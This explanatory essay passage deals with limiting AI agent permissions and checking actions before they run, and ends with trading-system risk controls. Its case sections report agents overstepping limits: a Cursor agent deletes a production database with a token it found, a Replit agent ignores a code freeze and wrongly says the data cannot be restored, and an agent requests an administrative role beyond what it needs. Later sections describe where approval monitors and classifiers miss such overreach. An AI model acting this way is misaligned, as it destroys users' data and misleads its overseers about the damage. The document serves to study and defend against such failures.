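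A narrow tool rules out most of the actions that a shell allows. An agent can't delete anything with a tool that only returns the last hundred lines of a log, however badly the agent misjudges the situation. A scoped token limits what an agent can do in an online service in the same way, because the service rejects any request outside the token's scope.

Both follow the rule of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder put into its standard form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wanted it mainly to limit damage from accidents and errors, so the rule applies to a well-meaning agent as much as to an attacker.

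### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on 25 April 2026, the day after it happened. Railway's account followed a few days later. Each company had reason to blame the other, but their accounts largely fit together:

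1. An agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch.
2. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway storage volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.
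4. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. The API asked for no confirmation and deleted it at once. The volume held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.
5. The volume's backups seemed to have gone too. The most recent one that PocketOS could recover was three months old.

The next morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

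Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, who announced the recovery on the Sunday. Crane had believed the backups were gone because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab explains that the older API route had also marked the backups as deleted, so they looked unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

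The data had existed all along, but the customer had no way to restore it. By the definition used here, the deletion was still not fully reversible, because the rental companies had lost their Saturday before anyone restored the database. The restoration took half an hour, but more than a day passed before it began, and that delay mattered much more.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced the API's new 48-hour delay, and the company also delayed the deletion of backups. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes, so the delay would have left him almost two days to cancel the deletion. But the delay doesn't limit what a token can do, so an agent that finds an account-wide token can still request the deletion of every volume in the account.

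### What the model misjudged and what the channel allowed

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation may not be accurate, because a language model writes such explanations after the event and they need not describe what led to the action. But the agent's main mistakes are clear from what it did.

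| What the model misjudged | What the channel allowed |
|---|---|
| It treated deleting a volume as a suitable fix for a credential mismatch | A token for managing domains could also delete volumes |
| It deleted a production volume during a staging task | The same token worked in both environments |
| It used a credential that nobody had given it for the task | A long-lived token was in a file that the agent could read |
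| It deleted the volume without asking | The API deleted the volume at once, with no confirmation |

PocketOS's project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane points out that he was also using one of the most capable models on the market. Neither the rules nor the choice of model limited what the token could do.

The threshold formula shows how much a narrower token could have helped. Suppose the fix would have saved $100 of an engineer's time, while losing the production database would cost $100,000. The agent should delete the volume only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the volume belongs to staging. If the token works only in staging, a mistaken request to delete a production volume returns an error, which might waste $5 of someone's time. The required confidence falls to about 5%, even though the agent is no better at telling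 staging from production.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had such a token. Crane wrote that nobody could limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists three kinds of token, which cover an account, a workspace, and a project or a single environment within it. A fourth method lets a user grant an outside app specific permissions. Narrower tokens therefore existed, but Crane seems partly right about operations, because the three kinds differ in where they work and Abdelwahab mentions no way to limit what they can do there. A token for managing the domains of live services would presumably need access to production, so even the narrowest suitable one might have been able to delete the database.

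Railway recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens that are never stored on the user's disk. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong if the agent also has a shell. The PocketOS agent used a token it had found by searching the developer's files. An agent with a narrow set of Railway tools and a shell could do the same, and could then do anything allowed by any credential the shell can read.

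### Three other deletions

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent not to proceed without approval. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the database. Removing its permission to write to the database would have enforced the freeze whether or not the agent followed the instruction.

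The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database from an earlier version. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, he could have lost recoverable data. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on an agent that caused damage to say whether the damage can be undone.

*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) describes the second case, from September 2026, in which an agent's judgment was correct but its action was much wider. A developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to refresh a copy of a project on a Windows computer. The existing script could not update the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them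 into the live project and deleted what it found there.

The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy. The developer identified the other 48,218, or 87%, as live project files. The agent was right that the old copy could be deleted, and more confidence in that judgment would not have saved any live files. The script needed to check where each folder really was before deleting its contents.

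The evidence for this case is weaker than for PocketOS. It comes from one developer's Reddit post, which TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says has since been deleted. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss. The mechanism is plausible, because a junction makes one folder's contents appear inside another.

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. He recovered them from Dropbox. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the recovery relied on Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't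 access. Nobody has disclosed which model or interface Baude used, so the cause of the deletion is unclear.

The developer with the Windows project also had a version history, but Git keeps it in a folder inside the project, and the script damaged that folder along with everything else. The developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. Both people had software that recorded earlier versions of their work, but only this developer's record was within reach of the agent's commands. A backup gives little protection against an agent's mistakes if the agent can delete it with the same permission as the original.

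### How often agents take irreversible actions

Stories like these can't show how common such accidents are. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that its customers' agents made through its public API. About 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude classified each call using the available context, including the system prompt and the conversation so far. Anthropic validated the classifications against internal data where possible, but for privacy reasons its staff could not inspect the customers' data themselves. They also could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether a person reviewed it later. Whether a deletion is reversible often depends on backups that don't appear in the conversation, so the classifier could have mistaken reversible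 deletions for irreversible ones, or the reverse.

Agents that make many calls also get more weight in the sample. A coding agent that edits files hundreds of times counts far more than an agent that sends one payment, and software engineering made up almost half of the calls. The share of agents that can do something irreversible may therefore be much higher than 0.8%. About a fifth of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry were in the irreversible class. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, which is a share of tool calls rather than of available tools.

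Neither figure measures harm. Most of the 8,000 irreversible actions may have been what the user wanted. If one in a hundred was a mistake, there would be about 80 irreversible mistakes in every million calls. Some would do far more damage than others. The script that deleted 55,550 files could have been one tool call, and so could a command that deletes one empty folder.

### How many users grant broad permissions

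Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default, but they could write rules that let certain commands run without approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, for example by permitting any command that starts with `python`.

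An interpreter rule is nearly as broad as allowing everything. A user may write one to let the agent run tests, but a Python program can also delete files, read credentials and send data over the internet. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had created a rule. About 48% of users had a very broad rule in the first case, and about 24% in the second.

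A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. These figures show how much authority users granted, but not how many had production credentials the agent could reach.

In August 2026, Claude Code's default changed to "auto mode", in which an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions and Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. These rules remain in the user's settings and apply again if the user switches to another mode.

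### The case for broad access

Users have good reasons to grant broad access. A developer often can't predict which commands a task will need, since fixing one bug may involve installing a package, restarting a service and writing a short script. An agent with a fixed list of narrow tools gets stuck at the first unanticipated step. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at business customers ship about 25% more code changes. The company sells the product, and its most active users may have adopted the mode first, so fewer interruptions may not explain the whole difference.

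Narrow permissions also take work to set up and maintain. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many do so without reading them, which fits the results of its experiment on human and automated approval. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, constant prompts were pushing engineers to turn off the checks. A strict system can therefore leave an agent with more access than a looser system that people are willing to use. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem. Another of their design principles was that protection should be easy enough for people to use correctly as a matter of routine.

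Whether a narrow token is worth creating depends on how often it will be used. Suppose an engineer takes 15 minutes to create one, at a cost of $25. Using a broad token instead adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per task of losing $100,000, or $10 on average. For a single task, the narrow token costs more than it saves. If it serves a hundred similar tasks, it costs 25 cents per task and is clearly worth creating. A platform that issues narrow tokens by default can do most of this work once for all its customers.

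Agents that set up their own permissions may ask for too much. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the attempt. Such agents therefore need a separate check that compares each request with the task.

Developers can also let an agent keep its shell but limit what the shell can reach. The agent can run any command on an isolated machine that holds a copy of the project and no production credentials. If it deletes everything there, the developer loses only the copy and the work done on it. This suits most programming, but some setups make it harder. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which restricts the files that commands can touch, doesn't run on Windows without an added Linux layer. Isolation also doesn't work for tasks that must change the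 live system, such as deploying a fix. For those, the developer has to limit which operations the agent can perform.

Another argument for broad access is that people can watch the agent and step in. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic sees this as a sign that experienced users supervise by monitoring. Monitoring can work when a task goes wrong slowly, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. The script on the Windows computer ran for 103 seconds and finished before the agent told the developer to stop and read its message.

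## Checks between the decision and the action

To stop an action as fast as the PocketOS deletion, a check has to finish before the action runs. In the three main designs, a person approves each action, a second model reviews it, or a rule sends different actions to different checks. The rule can depend on how likely an action is to be wrong, how much harm it would do and whether anyone could reverse it.

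### Approval by a person

Asking a person to approve an action helps only if they read the request and can tell what the action will do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Almost two-thirds often did so for at least one kind. The share who often did so for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

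Developers who carefully reviewed most of the code their agents wrote were not significantly more careful about approving actions. Of this group, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to review requests less. Those who inspected diffs, which list what changed in each file, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

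Permission prompts rarely show anything as concrete as a diff. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude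 Code's auto mode.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This loss of attention, called approval fatigue, explains only part of the result, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

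Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier stopped on its own. A person who saw only a few unusual requests might do better than these testers, but the experiment didn't test that.

Suppose an agent's proposals are right 99% of the time and neither reviewer ever blocks a good one. Without review, 1 in 100 actions would be wrong. Among approved actions, about 1 in 116 would still be wrong at the testers' catch rate, and about 1 in 900 at the classifier's. Deleting a storage volume with no undo required an error rate of no more than 1 in 10,001, so neither check would make this agent reliable enough to delete the volume.

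Anthropic was testing its own product, and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a developer with real data to lose may read prompts more carefully. But the test commands were clearly dangerous, while a real mistake can look like routine work. The programmer Simon Willison responded on his weblog the day after the announcement. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still let 11% of the commands through and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

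Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different tasks.

People can do better than 13.6% in other conditions. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required. The approval prompts stated the data, recipient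 or amount involved in plain language, and there were only 18 of them. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these features helped.

Another group in Yan's study wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. As a result, they blocked only 39.6% of the overreach. They saw about 11 prompts on average, fewer than the first group, so approval fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Some of this group were recruited later rather than randomly assigned, which makes the comparison less certain.

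A system that learned from such approvals would learn to allow too much. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approval as a stable preference.

### Review by a second model

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes the first published version of the classifier. It sorts actions into three tiers:

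1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without review. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Changes to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier is itself a language model and works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information more carefully and makes the final decision. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. They don't see the agent's explanations, because the agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision, or tool outputs, because these might contain planted instructions.

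Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The sample has only 52 cases, so the true miss rate for overreaching actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, and by November 2026 auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

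In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but mistook some sign of consent for consent to the full extent of the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent then force-pushes, which overwrites the history stored on the server. The user asked for a cleanup, but not for the history to be overwritten. In other cases, the classifier treated one earlier approval as covering later actions of the same kind.

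The user consents to something narrow, but the action affects much more than that, so getting better at spotting danger wouldn't fix this mismatch. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

One alternative, which Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose in *Designing for Doubt*, is for the agent to get everything ready, state what it is about to change, and wait for the user to approve that specific step. They tested a program that runs outside the agent and checks each tool call for missing information, unconfirmed conditions and missing authorization. Across seven models, it blocked between 87.5% and 91% of 120 hazardous simulated cases and allowed between 75% and 92% of 24 authorized ones.

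Instructing the agent to be careful was much less dependable than using the outside check. With the instructions, GPT-4o blocked 83.3% of the hazardous cases but completed only one of the 24 authorized tasks. With the outside check, it blocked 90% and completed 22.

OpenAI has a similar second-model reviewer for its Codex agent, but it reviews far fewer actions because Codex normally works in a sandbox and the reviewer sees only requests to go beyond it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In a separate test, the reviewer denied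 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached. OpenAI warns that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security, and it can't prevent harm that an agent does within the sandbox.

### Why the two kinds of error differ in cost

When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. A needless block therefore usually leads to just one retry, which is less harmful than failing to block a destructive action that can't be undone.

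The threshold formula for waiting applies here too, with the cost of a retry, d, in place of the cost of a delay. The check should allow an action only if its confidence that the action is right is above

L / (L + d)

Suppose a needless block costs 50 cents because the agent has to retry. If a wrong deletion would lose $10,000, the check should block the deletion whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 1 in 20,000. If someone could reliably reverse the deletion for $2, the check should allow it whenever the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 5. The check therefore needs different thresholds for reversible and irreversible actions. If the agent has no other way to do the task, a needless block loses the whole benefit of the action, so the check should accept a higher chance of a mistake.

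The same reasoning applies to the classifier's second stage. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions overreach. At the published rates, adding the second stage avoids about 809 needless blocks, which saves about $405 in retries, but it also lets through about one more overreaching action. The second stage is therefore worthwhile only if a missed action does less than about $390 of harm on average.

Using the first stage alone would also require people to step in much more often, which this calculation leaves out. At a block rate of 8.5%, a session would reach its limit of 20 blocks after about 235 ordinary actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. An operator could avoid most of these interruptions by using the cautious first stage alone for irreversible actions and both stages for everything else.

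### Reviewing effects instead of commands

A reviewer who sees only a command, such as `python script.py`, can't always tell what it will do. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary build files and rebuilds a program, but in some projects it could delete the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, a system that judges a command by what it does (*Shall We Approve?*, 2026).

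Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace and runs the command there with the network switched off. It then sends a second model a short report of the effects, such as which files changed and whether the command tried to connect to the internet. If the second model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on 682 development tasks with a hidden risk. Without any check, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. Auto mode reduced this to 14.8%, and Caper to 6.7%. They also built 102 tasks in which a routine command ran a project tool that deleted or overwrote a file it shouldn't have. Of these, 62.7% ended in harm with Auto mode and 7.8% with Caper. Each of these tasks had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper blocked a needed command in only 1% of the twins.

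These results are better evidence about the design of auto mode than about the product as Anthropic runs it. The researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash, another company's model, as the agent and an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier. They also designed the second set of tasks to expose what reviewers miss when they see only text.

When the second model had to predict a command's effects, only 3.9% of the 102 tasks still ended in harm, but it also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Seeing the actual effects let it distinguish the harmful tasks from their safe twins, which supports the idea that it needed better evidence rather than more caution.

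Caper's snapshots, like others, don't cover effects outside the workspace, such as a sent email. Caper also covers only shell commands. The PocketOS deletion was a request to an outside service. With the network off, Caper could have reported the attempted connection, but the reviewer wouldn't have seen what the request would delete.

### Choosing a check by likely error, consequence and reversibility

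Reviewing every action equally wastes effort on harmless ones. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, ban the most dangerous commands and leave most other decisions to auto mode's classifier. One of them uses auto mode for all his coding but checks each code review Claude writes before colleagues see it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

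Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose a formula for making this choice automatically. For each action, CASEL picks the check with the lowest value of

γ(1 − p)c + λk + μq

Here p is the system's confidence that the action is right, c is the harm the action would do if wrong, on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ is the share of errors that would get past the check. The check uses an amount k of computing and an amount q of people's attention, weighted by λ and μ. The first term is the harm that remains after the check, and the other two are the weighted amounts of computing and attention.

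Reversibility determines which checks are available. CASEL can run an action directly or send it to another automated check, which the researchers call verification. It can also try a reversible change in a sandbox first, or ask a person to approve a serious irreversible action. The table applies the formula to three actions, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, using λ = 0.02, μ = 0.015 and the researchers' assumptions about each check. The lowest value in each row is in bold.

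| Action | Harm if wrong (c) | Run directly | Verify | Sandbox | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.1 | **0.020** | 0.028 | – | – |
| Reversible edit | 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.054 | **0.045** | – |
| Irreversible transfer | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.096 | – | **0.061** |

A rule that looked only at confidence would treat all three actions alike.

Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL in a simulation with 20 repetitions, each of 6,000 runs of 20 actions. The actions were 58% read-only, 28% reversible and 14% irreversible. A run counted as harmful if at least one action with a consequence of 0.45 or more went wrong. Every method in the table used the same amount of computation, except the baseline with no checks.

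| How the system chose checks | Harmful runs | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.76% | 0% |
| By chance of error | 14.75% | 6.9% |
| By chance of error times consequence | 5.82% | 12.6% |
| CASEL's formula | 7.02% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with verification only | 15.53% | 0% |
| CASEL with a risk budget | 11.82% | 4.3% |

CASEL roughly halved the rate of harmful runs compared with choosing checks by the chance of error alone. It completed slightly fewer tasks without any error (47.0% compared with 48.8%) because it put less effort into preventing harmless mistakes.

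A simpler rule ranked actions by the chance of error multiplied by the severity of the consequence, and gave the highest-ranked actions the strongest check available. It produced slightly fewer harmful runs than CASEL but sent 45% more actions to a person, about 2.5 per run compared with 1.7. Most of the benefit therefore came from considering consequences at all, and CASEL's full formula mainly reduced the number of approvals.

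The gain disappeared when CASEL used only verification and did not factor in reversibility. That version also lacked its two strongest checks, the sandbox and human approval. The result therefore shows that matching checks to each kind of action helps, but not how much of the gain came from factoring in reversibility.

The risk budget made things worse. It added up the estimated harm from actions that CASEL had let through without a check. Once a run's total reached the limit, CASEL had to check actions it would otherwise have let through. Late in a run, many of these actions carried little risk, and the computation used to check them would have prevented more harm elsewhere.

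All of these results depend on how well each check works, which Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They assumed that verification leaves 42% of errors, a sandbox 15% and human approval 4%. When they halved the effectiveness of every check, CASEL's rate of harmful runs rose to 21.0%, still below the 24.3% for choosing by the chance of error. The formula also depends on a good estimate of that chance, and agents tend to be overconfident. When they halved the estimated chance of error in the simulation, 16.6% of runs were harmful.

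The assumption that people miss only 4% of dangerous commands looks especially optimistic, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86.4%. With that figure in the formula, asking a person about the irreversible transfer scores 0.209, which is worse than running it with no check, and CASEL would select verification instead. People who received only one or two requests per run, each stating plainly what would happen, might miss far fewer. An operator would have to measure their miss rate before relying on them for irreversible actions.

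## Trading systems

A person can't approve every action of a trading system that makes more than a thousand trades a second, so trading firms and exchanges rely mainly on automatic limits, which they have revised after several expensive accidents.

### From a signal to a trade

A trade begins with a signal, a reason to buy or sell, such as a client's instruction or a model's forecast that a share is too cheap. A trader or a program then decides how much to trade. An order management system records the order and runs the first checks. If the order is large, an algorithm splits this "parent order" into smaller "child orders". A router, the firm's order gateway, sends each child order to an exchange. The exchange matches it with someone else's order, which makes the trade binding on both sides.

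Many small orders can add up to a large position. Suppose a model is 55% confident that a share will rise by $1 rather than fall by $1, and a program buys 100 shares. The purchase gains $10 on average and can lose $100. If a fault sends the same order 10,000 times, the firm owns a million shares and can lose $1 million. Buying that many shares also pushes up the price, so the forecast, which was made for a purchase of 100 shares, no longer applies. The potential loss depends on how many orders the gateway will send before someone stops it.

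### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in the order settling its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the software and didn't retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled.

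In late July 2012, Knight installed new router code for a New York Stock Exchange program. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but the flag started Power Peg on the eighth.

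In about 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades for each order, at an average of only 100 shares per trade. By the time Knight stopped the router, in 80 of the stocks it had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold, and in the other 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought.

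Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and people generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, which wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. If the position grew steadily, it passed the limit in about a second. To fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

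Knight's failure involved ordinary software, not AI. The customers' orders were genuine and no model misjudged anything, so a better signal or a higher confidence threshold would have made no difference. The case is therefore evidence about the action channel. The SEC pointed out that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Such a check requires no forecast, because a customer's order for 500 shares should never lead to purchases of 5,000. An AI system sending orders through the same router would have needed the same check.

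### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup's London trading business, the software warned a trader. This account comes from the *Final Notice* (2024) of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how firms behave in markets, and the *Final Notice* (2024) of its Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees their financial soundness.

The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader checked one field meant to show the basket's value, but a price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.

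A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader can. The soft warning about the basket's total value contained only a message that the system couldn't find the value. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once, without reading the whole list, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that showed about $196 billion.

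| Stage | Value of the basket |
|---|---|
| Intended | $58 million |
| Entered | $444 billion |
| Left after the order system's hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Left after automatic suspensions | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. Several European indices had dropped briefly, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The team covering real-time monitoring that morning hadn't acted on 284 alerts about large orders. Another team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the cancellation.

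A pop-up with 711 warnings can lead to the same careless approval as a long series of permission prompts. The hard blocks worked on everyone, but most applied to one stock at a time. A limit of $2 billion per stock allows a 349-stock basket of up to $698 billion. Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had also used a hard limit on whole baskets, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident.

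Citigroup added a basket limit of $4 billion within two weeks. That limit is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so a smaller error could get through. Citigroup also cut the limit per stock to $250 million. The two regulators fined the firm about £61.6 million in total.

### The limits that markets built

Brokers and exchanges use several kinds of limit, which act at different points in the chain.

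| Limit | What it does | Effect on the action | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade checks | Reject orders that are too large, look like duplicates or take the firm over a total | Narrows it | Mistakes below the limits |
| Price bands | Reject orders priced too far from a reference price | Narrows it | Unwanted orders at a normal price |
| Trading halts | Pause trading after a sharp price move | Slows it | Faults that barely move the price |
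| Kill switch | Cancels a firm's unfilled orders and blocks new ones | Stops it, and reverses only the unfilled part | Completed trades |
| Trade cancellation | Voids completed trades at extreme prices | Reverses it | Unwanted trades at a normal price |

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires pre-trade checks. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that a broker with direct access to an exchange must check each order before sending it, whether a person or a computer created it. The broker has to block orders that exceed limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a set total. The total matters most for a fault like Knight's, since its trades averaged only 100 shares. The broker chooses the dollar amount of that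 total but must be able to justify it.

Knight was already subject to this rule, but that didn't ensure that its limits were in the right place. It had checks in earlier parts of its system but too few between the router and the market. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in the case, its first under the rule.

*Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry association FIA, describes another narrow limit that suits Knight's fault. A firm can cap how many times a strategy trades and re-enters the market, and switch the strategy off at the cap until an authorized person restarts it. FIA also recommends limiting how many messages a participant can send per second, which slows a runaway program. These limits should never block order cancellations, because blocking them would also slow the recovery.

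Price bands move with the market so that normal trading can continue. Knight had its own version, which kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best price available. It didn't cover orders that arrived before the opening, as the 212 orders did. Even if it had covered them, the faulty orders could have continued until the price moved that far.

Trading halts give people time to check what is happening. According to FIA, a short pause typically lasts a few seconds, and a longer one, called a circuit breaker, lasts a few minutes. Citigroup's algorithm also had an internal halt that suspended selling in a stock once its price had moved by 15%. The firm had raised this threshold from 5% as a temporary change during the turbulence of March 2020, but nobody was responsible for changing it back and the firm never reviewed it. The FCA found that the old setting would have reduced the amount sold.

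Exchanges have much the same rule as FINRA, the brokers' regulator, and cancel completed trades only at extreme prices (Federal Register notice, 2010). On the day of Knight's fault, the New York Stock Exchange examined trades in about 140 stocks and cancelled those in six. Knight had to close most of its positions at whatever price it could get. The chance of reversal in the threshold formula is therefore close to zero for an ordinary mistaken trade.

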